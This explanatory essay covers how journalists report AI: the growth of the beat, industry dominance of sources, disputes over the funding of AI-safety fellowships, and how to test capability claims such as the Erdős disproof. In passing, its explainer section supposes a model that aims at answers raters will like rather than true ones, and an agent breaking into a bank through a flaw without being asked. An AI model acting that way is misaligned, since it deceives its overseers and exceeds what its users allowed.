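# How journalists report AI breakthroughs and explain the case for AI safety

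## Who covers AI and what they have to explain

Journalism about artificial intelligence (AI) tells the public what AI systems can do, who builds them and what effects they may have. Until 2022 a small number of specialists did most of it. Large news organisations now treat AI as a beat with its own reporters, and journalists on most other beats encounter it too. Much of the job is explaining, because few readers know how engineers build these systems, and even fewer know why some of the researchers who built them think advanced AI could escape human control. That worry is a large part of what people mean by "AI safety", and it is hard to explain in an 800-word article.

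### How the beat grew

Before 2022, stories about AI were occasional and had little in common. In March 2016, newspapers around the world covered a match in which a program from DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Two months later, the American newsroom ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS, software meant to predict whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years. COMPAS was about equally accurate for Black and white defendants but produced twice as many false positives for Black defendants, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *How to report better on artificial intelligence*. Full-time AI reporters were rare. Cade Metz of the New York Times, in an interview for The Objective's *Should journalism have an industry-wide ethics policy for covering artificial intelligence?* (2026), recalled being "essentially the only reporter covering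 this stuff" at the paper when ChatGPT came out.

In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers typed questions in fluent prose. AI coverage surged in 2023 and overtook earlier technology stories such as cryptocurrency, according to Straight Arrow News' *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*. Metz compares the change to the arrival of the internet in the 1990s, when a technical subject became part of every reporter's beat at once.

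The idea that AI might kill everybody became general news on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories held that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and they ranked that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, winners of computing's highest prize, Sam Altman of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories.

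The Center for AI Safety's statement was twenty-two words long because its signatories disagreed about what the threat would look like and how to stop it, as Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023) explains. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told the New York Times that a long menu of remedies "dilutes the message". The organisers also hoped a short text would open the discussion, because people found it difficult to voice such fears, according to the preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023).

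The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk gives no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen, so everyone who retold it had to add something. The headline of the center's own press release already put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", which compares the size of the two risks. The signatories had only said that reducing the risk from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as nuclear war. The press release led with scientists, while the headlines in the Times and at DW led with industry leaders and executives.

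Who leads matters because the best-known objection was about motive. Critics argued that company chiefs were talking up the danger to make themselves look powerful and responsible. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, wrote that "AI bros" were shouting about a monster to distract people from data theft, energy use and biased systems. That motive fits a chief executive with a product to sell better than it fits Bengio, a university professor, or Hinton, who had left Google that month. The worry about distracting the public applies whoever signed. John Mecklin, editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, said in the Columbia Journalism Review interview that the warnings would be useful if they moved governments to start managing the technology, and that scientists differed widely on whether a machine capable of threatening humanity would ever exist.

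In January 2024 Jack Clark, who had covered AI for Bloomberg before becoming head of policy at the AI company Anthropic, told Axios (2024) that the media "actually cares about AI now". News organizations have continued to expand their AI coverage. In a staff memo of August 2026, TIME (2026) announced new senior correspondents in Washington and London, a reporter's move to San Francisco to cover the laboratories, and plans to publish its AI newsletter five days a week. The Times, the Wall Street Journal and even *Variety*, which covers the film and television business, now each have a dedicated AI reporter, according to *As AI advances, journalists face hard questions to ask big tech* (Bangura and Coburn, 2026).

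More coverage of AI has not made readers more satisfied. Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, found that reporting on the AI debate leaves the public "uncomfortably short on answers". After an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 over fears for humanity, Bode (2026) complained in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* that the press's obsession with doomsday crowds out coverage of ordinary regulators' failure.

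### Who does the reporting

Reporters who cover AI work to very different schedules. Science reporters usually start from a research paper. Journals often send them the paper some days early, on condition that nobody publishes before a set time, which gives them time to call scientists who had no part in the work. AI companies mostly announce results on their own websites and on their own dates, so science reporters covering AI lose much of that time.

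Technology and business desks move on to the next product before anyone can check whether the last one worked. "The system rewards what's new to the marketplace," Marisa Porto, who teaches journalism at the University of North Carolina, told Straight Arrow News. Charlie Warzel of *The Atlantic* also described reporters swarming around whatever subject fills their own social media feeds, because they assume the whole world is discussing it.

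These desks are also the closest to the companies, but that doesn't always give them access to the leaders. A Wall Street Journal reporter interviewed in PEN America's *Is fear around AI overblown?* likened reporting on firms of this size to covering a country. Some business reporters cover only one corporation. According to an article that Roush excerpted in *When a biz reporter covers just one company* (2026), they spend years collecting its secrets and rarely meet its leaders. A magazine can get more access. In a memo, TIME's editors said that a cover story they had just run on OpenAI drew on "unprecedented access". The memo also included plans for a forum in Washington for AI leaders, which means TIME sometimes hosts the people it investigates.

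Specialist newsletters have room for editorial judgements that a daily news desk could hardly make. One April 2026 edition of Eye on AI, from Fortune (2026), opened by admitting that so much had happened at OpenAI that it was "hard to know where to start". It then led with three items about Anthropic, on the guess that they would matter more in the long run.

Podcast hosts tend to declare their positions. Ed Zitron's Better Offline is hostile to the industry, and so is Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, which Bender hosts with the sociologist Alex Hanna. Technology investors also have their own outlets. The Nation (2026) recounts that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz hired journalists to run a media operation after it soured on the established press. In spring 2026, The Information reported on OpenAI's purchase of the podcast TBPN.

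Documentary makers are the slowest of all. Greg Kohs's film about the DeepMind match, *AlphaGo*, reached audiences a year after the last game. Such a delay is fine for a story that has ended, but it works poorly for covering a fast-moving technology.

Other reporters cover AI without having it in their job title. Stephanie Sugars of the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker told Bangura and Coburn that a story can begin with a patient, or with a worker whose job an algorithm evaluated, rather than with how a language model works. Niamh McIntyre of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism finds stories among the lowest-paid workers in the AI industry, such as data labelers. McIntyre described this method at a March 2026 conference covered in the Reuters Institute's *AI and the Future of News 2026* (2026).

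Technical training is uneven across all these groups. Karen Hao, later one of the best-known reporters on AI, barely understood it when she started at *MIT Technology Review* and spent her first years learning the research. Jasmine Sun, a newsletter writer who contributes to *The Atlantic*, told The Objective that she had met technology journalists who had never used ChatGPT. The Guardian has made training mandatory, covering how the models work and why journalists should be suspicious of their output.

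Reporters can also start covering AI through a fellowship from Tarbell, a nonprofit centre for AI journalism. It provides ten weeks of instruction and nine months in a newsroom, with stipends that start at $60,000. Some of Tarbell's money comes from groups that warn about AI risk. In 2025, a fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had sent legal threats to nonprofits that criticised it. OpenAI complained to NBC that one of Tarbell's funders, the Future of Life Institute, appeared in the story. NBC then added a disclosure, as Tani (2025) reported in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*. Tarbell's director replied that funders have no say over coverage and that OpenAI had not addressed the story's findings. Readers should have been told about the funding from the start, but it did not make the story wrong.

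AI companies also pay some news publishers. Axios has a paid deal with OpenAI, which Axios chief executive Jim VandeHei defended to Columbia Journalism Review as a fair price for content. The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright in December 2023. In *AI, journalism and the uncertain future of the public square*, its publisher, Sulzberger, urged other publishers to resist "abuses by AI companies". A reporter covering AI may well work for a business partner of the company in the story, or for a publisher that is suing it.

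Reporters disagree about how close they should be to the industry. Sun thinks more of them should live in San Francisco, since nobody would cover the White House from across the country. Metz, who lives there, thinks Silicon Valley reporters miss how differently people see the technology in Toronto, Europe and China. Sun also wants reporters to accept that founders mean what they say, while Zitron answers that the companies are "actively incentivized to mislead you". These last two positions are more compatible than they seem, because a sincere founder with a lot of money at stake can still be wrong, so reporters need to check the forecasts either way. In an interview excerpted in Roush's *What's driving AI coverage for Fields of The Verge* (2025), Hayden Field of *The Verge* describes regularly comparing what companies promise with what their products do. Field finds that some AI agents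 do less than their makers promised, while systems in science and biomedicine often exceed expectations.

### What they have to explain

Joanna Kao of the Pulitzer Center complained at the Reuters Institute conference that journalists write about "AI" without explaining which AI they mean. The term covers systems with very little in common, such as COMPAS, which scores defendants, and ChatGPT.

Most of the current argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Engineers build a neural network, which is in effect an enormous formula with adjustable numbers, and use a training program to set those numbers, rather than writing the model line by line as they would tax software. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion adjustable numbers.

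In the first stage of training, the program feeds the network a stretch of text, and the network computes a probability for every word that might come next (strictly, for every token, which may be a fragment of a word). The program then calculates a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next word. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred. The program adjusts all the network's numbers slightly in whatever direction would have made the penalty smaller. After trillions of words, the network produces fluent text and has learned much of what its training text was about, because information about chemistry helps in predicting the next word of a chemistry book.

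A second stage turns this predictor into a product. Developers train it on examples of good answers. They also give it tasks to attempt, score the attempts using human ratings or an automatic check, and adjust the numbers to make high-scoring attempts more likely. PMJA's *Near Now AI Vocabulary*, a glossary for journalists in American public media, defines a large language model as a system that predicts the next words "rather than 'knowing' the answer". This definition describes the first stage fairly but leaves out the second, which accounts for much of what newer models can do.

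The safety worry also starts at the second stage. The code that developers write specifies the training procedure and the arithmetic, but not what the finished model will aim at. ("Aim" here means the results that a model's outputs tend to steer towards, and implies nothing about feelings.) Any aims the model has lie somewhere in its billions of numbers. Developers can print every number, but none is labelled, and researchers can so far interpret only parts of them.

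Watching a model's behavior does not fully reveal its aims, because training rewards outputs and different aims can produce the same outputs. If human raters score the answers, a model that aims for true answers and one that aims for answers the raters will like should get the same scores as long as the raters can spot falsehoods. The two models give different answers on questions where the raters can't.

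Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. A misaligned system pursues other aims. AI safety research is the broader work of understanding, measuring and preventing harm from AI systems, including loss of control over them.

Nearly every story mentions a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks, such as a few hundred mathematics problems, on which researchers score and compare AI systems. Using the same tasks makes scores comparable, but a benchmark covers only what its designers thought to include. That is a problem when companies present their models as "everything machines", as Bender told the Columbia Journalism Review. The choice of score also matters, since COMPAS looked even-handed when judged by accuracy but not when judged by false positives.

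An AI agent is a model set up to carry out many steps by itself. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it in a browser or a terminal, and the result goes back to the model as new text. This loop repeats until the job ends. Unlike a chatbot's error, which stays on the screen until someone acts on it, an agent's error may delete a file before anyone sees it.

### Three questions in one story

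With these terms, a reporter can separate three questions that stories often merge: what a system can do, how it behaves, and what people should do about it. Suppose a model can find an unknown flaw in a bank's software. That is a capability, and a demonstration is enough to prove it. But the demonstration gives almost no information about whether the same model, working as an agent on an unrelated job, would break into the bank through that flaw without being asked. To learn that, someone has to watch many runs under varied conditions. Whether the developer should release the model depends on both answers and on how much risk people will accept so that banks can find their flaws before thieves do.

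Someone who confuses these questions might report proof that a model could do harm as proof that it intends harm, or treat a record of good conduct as evidence that the model is too weak to matter. The 2023 extinction statement is almost entirely about what people should do, but a hurried reader could easily mistake it for news about what ChatGPT had become able to do that spring.

Forecasts about work are similarly muddled. Sun, defending the sincerity of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited his prediction that half of white-collar jobs will disappear by 2030. Whether that happens depends partly on what AI systems will be able to do and partly on whether employers will trust them. A benchmark score is evidence only about what the systems can do.

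## Where AI stories come from

Reporters depend on others for almost all the evidence they need about a new AI model. For a frontier model, that evidence usually belongs to the company selling it, which ran the tests and keeps the training data and the records of failed attempts. Reporters can try the product, but an afternoon with a chatbot won't show them how often it goes wrong over ten thousand questions, and hardly anyone outside the company can try an unreleased model.

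### From announcement to article

Suppose a company announces that its new model has solved 90% of the problems on a mathematics benchmark. The reporter starts with a blog post and perhaps a technical paper. These will include the score, but they may omit the number of attempts the model had at each problem, its results on benchmarks where it did badly, and any check on whether the problems were already in its training data. Often only the company can supply those facts, and a reporter who doesn't know they are missing won't ask for them.

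Announcements also arrive faster than journalists can check them. One British technology journalist interviewed for *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (Brennen, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) estimated getting at least one email a day that mentioned AI. Some of the journalists in the study strongly denied writing stories from press releases, while others said they did it regularly.

For a big launch, a company may brief some reporters early, as journals do. The company decides which reporters to brief and whether they may show the paper to an outside expert. Reporters who aren't briefed have to catch up once the others publish. Studies that count the sources in published articles can't measure any of this, because the articles seldom show that a briefing took place.

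Next the reporter needs someone outside the company to judge the claim, and academics are the obvious choice. Brennen and colleagues took the 150 most-cited AI academics in Britain and the 150 most-cited in the United States, all with university email addresses, and counted how often 114 news outlets had mentioned each of them up to September 2019. The 16% who also had industry ties received 64.8% of the mentions but only 18.3% of the academic citations. More than half of the academics in each country were never mentioned. In the study's statistical model, an industry tie was associated with about 35 times as many mentions in Britain and 21 times as many in the United States, though both estimates are very uncertain. The number of citations, a rough measure of standing among other researchers, had no detectable relation to news mentions.

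Two explanations fit these numbers. Technology companies have large press offices that few universities can match, and these may get their researchers into the news. Or the companies may hire academics who are already famous. (One journalist complained that DeepMind had "bought up everybody".) The count includes both people who were the subject of a story and people who commented on someone else's work, so it overstates how much of the supposedly independent comment comes from people with a stake. Still, a reader who sees "professor of computer science" may not know that the professor also works part-time at Google.

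Reporters go back to experts who have given good quotes before, because finding a new one takes time and a stranger may say nothing usable. Some reporters don't call an expert at all. A tabloid technology reporter described to Brennen and colleagues a practice of rewriting what other journalists had gathered, and called it "bridging the line with stealing". One scientist's remark can then appear in a dozen articles, and a reader who sees it in three of them may reasonably assume that three reporters asked around and reached the same view.

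When the article is ready, the reporter still doesn't know the most useful fact, which is whether the result holds up when other people try it. Finding out can take weeks, longer than the deadline allows. Marisa Porto, the journalism teacher, told Straight Arrow News that being even a day late can hurt a story. Several of the journalists whom Brennen and colleagues interviewed also had traffic targets, which pushed them towards subjects that had drawn readers before. An editor may then write a headline that claims more than the article does. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Columbia Journalism Review that such headlines reach lawmakers, and that she and others then have to correct the resulting policy.

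### How much of the coverage starts with industry

The best-known figures on where AI stories come from date from 2018, when the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, at Oxford, published an analysis of eight months of AI coverage in six British outlets. *Making Robots Public* (Wolfson College, Cambridge, 2019) lists the outlets as the *Telegraph*, the *Mail*, the *Guardian*, HuffPost, the BBC and the UK edition of *Wired*. The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* reports that nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements or initiatives. The products included smartphones, running shoes and sex robots. Elon Musk appeared in 12% of the articles.

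Industry also supplied 33% of the sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. That was almost twice the academic share and six times the government share. The institute's summary gives the 33% as a share of articles, but Brennen, who led the study, and Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, give it as a share of unique sources. The second version is weaker because it doesn't show how many articles relied on industry alone. The 60% figure measures what a story was about, not whether the reporter believed the company, so even a scathing review of an AI product would count towards it.

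Two later counts had very different results. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) found that 67% of the people quoted in a sample of New York Times articles from January to March 2024 worked in the commercial technology industry. *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?* (Lüders, Promies and colleagues) found business and science equally represented in 905 articles on text-generating AI from ten German newspapers and magazines.

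| Coverage | What the researchers counted | From industry | From academia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six UK outlets, eight months, published 2018 | Unique sources | 33% | 17% |
| New York Times, January to March 2024 | People quoted | 67% | Part of the remaining 33% |
| Ten German titles, November 2022 to April 2024 | People quoted on language models | 30% | 30% |

These numbers don't form a trend, because they come from different countries and use different units. The Times also reports on the companies as businesses, and a story about a row at OpenAI has to quote people from OpenAI. Still, the paper relied on industry sources even though it had sued OpenAI only days before Barakat's sample begins.

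Barakat notes that some articles called people from the industry "AI experts", while another called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". The professor's distance from the companies should make the comment more valuable, but the label makes the professor sound not fully informed.

The German balance between scientists and businesspeople is also less reassuring when the experts are sorted by the kind of knowledge they brought, as Lüders and colleagues did. About 41% could develop AI applications, and most of them worked for AI or software companies. Another 25% offered moral judgements. Only 20% could explain from research how the systems work and where they fail. A newspaper can thus quote as many scientists as businesspeople and still have few people who can check a company's technical claim. The two coders agreed too little on these categories for firm conclusions, and Lüders and colleagues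 treat these results as tentative.

None of the three counts reaches 2025, and the more recent work gives a direction rather than a percentage. *AI Hype in Journalism* (Dodds, Mine and colleagues, 2026) introduces a special issue of *Digital Journalism* on how hype gets into the news. One of the findings it brings together is that reporters relied on government officials and administrators for stories about "automation", then turned to technology executives once "AI" became the usual word. Part of this shift may have happened because companies now build most of the systems in the news. Coverage in three American dailies was also more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools, according to *Disappointment or hype?*.

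Dodds and colleagues describe journalists as both makers and watchers of hype, using the Associated Press as their example. People there relabelled existing automation projects as AI, which helped them get funding and status for the work. It is awkward for a news organisation to doubt a company's promises about AI when it has made the same promises to its own funders.

### What a sceptical reporter can ask for

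In July 2023, computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, investigative reporter Hilke Schellmann and data journalist Ari Sen published the Columbia Journalism Review guide that the earlier COMPAS example came from. Their advice falls under four headings, each about how to avoid being fooled in a particular way.

Reporters are advised to distrust publicity and to ask people who know the field in which the tool will be used. The company Social Sentinel claimed that its software could use students' social media posts to spot those at risk of harming themselves. The *Dallas Morning News* asked experts, who didn't need to know machine learning to explain that nobody can reliably predict suicidal thoughts from a single post. Emily Bender makes the same point about a vendor who promised to revolutionise mental health care, saying that reporters should call people who know how therapy works.

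The second piece of advice is to ask what data the developers used for training, so that reporters don't assume a tool that works on one group of people will work on another. To filter job applications, Amazon's researchers trained a model on the résumés of past hires, most of whom were men. The model discriminated against women, and Amazon scrapped it in 2017. The guide also suggests asking whether people agreed to the use of their data and who labelled it, since OpenAI had paid Kenyan workers $2 an hour to label offensive content, as *Time* reported earlier that year.

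Developers usually get a model's score by training it on part of their data and testing it on the rest. A result of "95% accuracy" shows that the model works on more data of the same kind, but not that it works in a different hospital with different patients. Accuracy can also be the wrong measure. If 5% of patients have a disease, a program that declares everyone healthy is 95% accurate but misses every case. The guide therefore has reporters ask which error is worse. In cancer screening, a false alarm leads to an unnecessary test, while a missed tumour may go untreated until it is too late.

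The last source of AI stories is what happens after a launch. Epic, a large American health software company, released a tool in 2016 to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it although no outsider had validated it. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan found that it worked much worse than Epic had advertised. A year later, after further investigations by *Stat News*, Epic stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version. In Rotterdam, reporters from Lighthouse Reports and *Wired* examined a welfare fraud model and its training data themselves. The model did little better than random guessing. Reporters are in the best position when they can examine a system directly, because the company or agency no longer decides which facts come out.

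The guide works best for a tool with one job. No single test covers all of a frontier model's uses, and the companies that build these models seldom publish their training data in any detail. Some of this thinking comes from an earlier list, *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022), which is more visibly out of date. The first pitfall it lists is describing AI systems as acting without human supervision, or implying that they may soon do so. This was sound advice about the grading software of 2022, but AI agents now carry out long jobs with no person approving each step, and a reporter who followed the rule to the letter would describe them inaccurately.

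The guide also offers little help with claims about future danger. It focuses on what AI is doing to people today, which is a defensible choice, and asks for evidence from real use. But no such evidence can exist for a catastrophe that hasn't happened. To judge the 2023 extinction statement, a reporter needs a way to weigh an argument as well as a way to check a product.

### Access, deals and lawsuits

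A reporter who asks all these questions will annoy some of their most important sources. According to the Public Tech Media Lab's summary of the views of Dodds and other media scholars, journalists get carried along by new technology partly because they fear being left behind and want to stay on good terms with the technology sector. Access to a company is useful because a reporter without it may never hear about test results the company decided not to publish, but the company can withdraw that access at any time without giving a reason.

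Publishers have interests of their own, which the reporter may have had no say in. Two more newspapers, The Seattle Times and Newsday, sued OpenAI and Microsoft in New York in September 2026 (*Complaint*, 2026). The online outlets Raw Story and AlterNet had sued OpenAI in 2024 but not Microsoft, because they had a news partnership with Microsoft, as Bauder (2024) reported for the Associated Press. *The Intercept*, which had no such partnership, sued both. A commercial tie can therefore determine whom a publisher sues, but these cases don't show whether it also changes what the publisher prints.

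A publisher with a licensing deal has a reason to want the AI company to prosper, while one that is suing the company has a reason to want it found at fault. These interests may not influence the publisher's journalists, but readers can't allow for them without knowing about them. The Intercept (2024) handled this well by disclosing its lawsuit against OpenAI within an article about the actor Scarlett Johansson's complaint that the company had imitated her voice.

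News organisations also depend on the same companies for tools. CJR's *Artificial Intelligence in the News* examined this problem through interviews with 134 news workers at 35 organisations. In September 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced more than 400 free ChatGPT subscriptions for graduate students and staff at two leading American journalism schools. It already supported a training programme that had reached over 165 newsrooms, and that year it had run sessions at the conferences of four journalists' associations. OpenAI and Microsoft also put $10 million, half of it in software credits, into a fellowship programme at the Lenfest Institute, which supports local news. ProPublica, the newsroom that investigated COMPAS, has since joined the programme.

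The Lenfest fellows are engineers who build tools for newsrooms. They don't report on AI companies, which is an important difference from the fellowships that have drawn most of the criticism. But a student who learns the trade on one company's product, while that company pays for the training, also learns what normal use of AI looks like. It would be odd to worry about influence only when the money comes from people who fear the technology.

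### Who pays for AI reporters

The fellowships under attack are run by the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, whose disclosure dispute with OpenAI came up earlier. The program grew from seven fellows in 2024 to sixteen in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. In a funding appeal, the center said it planned to have twenty fellows in 2026, including five senior ones, and to double its yearly reporting grants from $400,000 to $800,000. It was seeking another $6.4 million. Tarbell lists the Guardian, Bloomberg, *Time* and NBC News among the newsrooms that took fellows in the previous year, and offers senior fellows between $90,000 and $110,000.

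Tarbell also publishes *Transformer*, a publication about AI for decision-makers. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, according to Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics*. This foundation, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, manages the giving of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It is a leading funder of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Many of the movement's members consider advanced AI one of the greatest dangers to humanity. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists other funders, including the Future of Life Institute, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund. Tarbell says it turns down anonymous gifts above $10,000, so its funding is not much of a secret, but the reader of a fellow's article would have to look it up.

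The accusation is that the money pays for alarming coverage. The *Washington Examiner* reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and reported that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics. It gave no counts and did not compare the fellows with other reporters on the same desks, which is the comparison needed to test the accusation. Its examples include deepfakes, cheating with AI, the energy use of data centres and chatbots that might encourage self-harm. Any AI reporter in 2025 would have covered those topics, and most of them have nothing to do with human extinction. The *Examiner* also found some favourable stories.

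The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* is much more hostile, but its central argument is better. It argues that whoever chooses which pitches to fund has editorial power before anyone writes a word, so a promise not to touch the copy does not remove that power. Tarbell's own notices support part of this. For its 2025 fellowship, Tarbell sought people concerned about the potential risks of advanced AI. For 2026, it sought applicants who are "thinking deeply about the implications". In the 2026 call, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Tarbell told readers that journalists can "drive engagement with specific policy proposals". That is an unusual thing for a journalism charity to offer, though the notice also mentions holding AI companies to account.

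The grants look less one-sided. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *DEADLINE* carried a 2026 notice of grants of $1,000 to $20,000 for reporting in six areas, including AI policy, military and government uses, and labour. A reporter who dismisses fears of human extinction could propose a story in one of these areas.

Tarbell says, as it did in the NBC dispute, that a firewall keeps its donors out of its fellows' work. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and Vox Media told Tani that the fellows answer to the newsrooms' own editors. Tani thinks editors should hesitate before accepting such reporters, but credits them with scoops, some favourable to AI and some critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI. The scoops critical of Anthropic count against the simplest version of the charge, because Tani describes Coefficient Giving's predecessor as having ties to the company.

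NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025), the story OpenAI complained about, mainly claimed that at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI had received subpoenas in the company's legal fight with Elon Musk. Subpoenas are documents, so anyone can check whether they exist, no matter who pays the reporter. The funding mattered for the word "intimidation", which was the nonprofits' own judgement.

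The firewall covers what fellows write once they arrive, but not who gets chosen. It also doesn't change the fact that a newsroom with a free AI reporter will run more AI stories than one without. The *Examiner* noted that NBC took on its fellow a month before it announced large layoffs. Such subsidies are common in journalism. Two of the three people who wrote the 2023 reporting guide held AI fellowships from the Pulitzer Center, another nonprofit. On present evidence, the money has probably increased the amount of AI coverage and drawn in people who already took the risks seriously. Nobody has shown that it made the stories less accurate.

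### What readers should know about the people quoted

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who researches how the media cover technology, thinks this funding is part of a larger omission. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she argues that reporters who quote warnings about AI catastrophe rarely mention effective altruism and the rationality movement, from which many of the warnings come. The rationality movement aims to improve how people reason, and grew up around the online forum LessWrong and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. She says three rich donors, Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, funded hundreds of organisations concerned with the danger but seldom appeared in the coverage.

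When a story raises fears of AI out of control, Weiss-Blatt wants reporters to explain who is giving the warning, what ideas shaped it, and who pays for the work. She doesn't ask them to denounce the people giving the warnings. Her best example is the Future of Life Institute. It received more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency in 2021, and readers who know that will picture it differently from readers told only that it is a small nonprofit lobbying in Washington.

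She is right that this is relevant, especially the money, but her questions can't settle whether a warning is correct. She calls the scenarios "riddled with holes" without identifying them, and a reporter who copied that method would tell readers who is connected to whom instead of examining the argument. Some of the people who warn don't fit that network very well either. Hinton and Bengio spent decades in neural network research, and a story that presented their fears as the product of effective altruist money would mislead its readers.

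Weiss-Blatt advises asking about motives whenever anyone makes sweeping predictions under uncertainty, and that should include a chief executive who promises to cure most diseases. The executive's fortune depends on the company's value, and the investors who fund it need others to believe the promise. Weiss-Blatt says she concentrates on the pessimists because they want to stop other people's work while the optimists build, but her own evidence blurs the line between the two camps. She quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, boasting that its ideas had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. If reporters should disclose a campaigner's belief in those ideas when the campaigner talks about extinction, they should do the same for these leaders.

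Critics disagree about whose purposes the frightening stories serve. Weiss-Blatt sees the influence of effective altruists, while Joanna Kao of the Pulitzer Center told the Reuters Institute conference that stories which make AI seem scary are often "big tech narratives". A rule that applied to only one side would commit journalists to one of these theories before anybody had tested it.

If reporters applied disclosure rules evenly, most disclosures would concern the industry, because reporters quote it so much. Many would need no extra words, since an article that quotes Sam Altman already names OpenAI. Readers miss less visible ties, such as a professor's second job at a laboratory, an expert's shares, the publisher's licensing deal, or the foundation that funds a fellow's salary, and a reporter can disclose each in one clause. Beliefs are harder to disclose, because "effective altruist"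 can inform one reader and sound like a sneer to another, and an 800-word story has no room to explain the movement fairly. Reporters should disclose financial ties and employment whenever they bear on the story's subject, but can leave the intellectual history for an article long enough to include the argument as well.

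## Reporting a new capability

A paper on an AI result specifies what the system did, under which conditions and by which measure. A headline has room for about ten words, so it leaves out most of the conditions. Science reporters knew this problem long before AI. Cutts (2026) warns in *This is how a science paper becomes science news* that anyone who looks at an end result without the process behind it is likely to end up confused and wrong.

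Cutts also wrote *AI is Changing Science* (2026), a guide for The Open Notebook, a nonprofit that trains science journalists. The guide advises reporters to learn the basic principles, strengths and weaknesses of the very different technologies labeled "AI", and to work out when a scientist's use of AI is noteworthy. Cutts thinks that knowing a beat well helps reporters recognize hype. For instance, an astronomy reporter knows that astronomers have for years used machine learning to sort pictures of galaxies, so another team doing it isn't news.

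### What to ask of a capability claim

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its unreleased models had disproved a conjecture by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points are placed on a flat sheet. Live in the Future explains that in 1946 Erdős found that a slightly skewed square grid gives a count that grows barely faster than n, and conjectured that no arrangement could do much better.

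A reporter first has to establish what the model did. It produced a family of arrangements that beat the grid by a fixed power of n. This shows that Erdős's conjecture is false but leaves open how large the count can get, so "disproves" is a better verb for the headline than "solves".

A result also needs a comparison. OpenAI compared this one with the grid, and quoted a 2005 book that calls the question possibly the best known in its field. Because the book came out twenty years before the result, it shows that OpenAI didn't invent the problem's reputation. Many announcements make a weaker comparison, such as with the company's own previous model.

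People chose the problem, and the model found the construction. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, staff gave the conjecture to a language model trained for general reasoning and asked it whether Erdős was right. The model then generated hundreds of pages of working. A reporter would want to know how many other famous conjectures the staff had tried, since the headline would be the same whether the model succeeded in its only attempt or in one of five hundred. Cost is relevant too, because a university department may not be able to afford to get similar results this way. In September OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, links to a report that the company spent millions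 on it.

Reporters should then ask whether the answer had already been published. A model trained on much of the published literature, or able to search the web, may return somebody else's proof. Finding a forgotten proof is useful, but it is a different capability from producing a new one.

Journalists next need to establish who checked the result and how. Outside mathematicians checked the proof of the unit distance result and wrote a companion paper explaining it. Other announcements come with a computer-checked proof, or with a score that only the company has calculated. The type of check determines which verb a journalist can accurately use to describe the result.

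Finally, readers want to know what changes in practice. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, handled this well when an AI system proved a conjecture that he and Andris Ambainis had posed about quantum computers. Aaronson (2026) opened *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* with a version "For Dummies". He wrote that an AI had solved a big open problem, that this doesn't change how anyone builds quantum computers, and that the theorem rules out a kind of speedup most experts already doubted. Most news stories leave out the second point, which is the one that would stop readers from drawing the wrong conclusion.

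### The Fourier transform, from paper to headline

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated mathematical results. Aaronson put the number at 372 results, Williams at 706, and the Lean blog Xena at 722 papers. One result, on the Fourier transform, is a good test of reporting because it is historic but has almost no practical effect.

A Fourier transform takes a signal, stored as a list of numbers, and calculates how much of each frequency the signal contains. If the numbers are measurements of air pressure in a recording of a chord, the transform recovers the notes. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) points out that MRI scanners, audio compression and mobile phones all depend on it.

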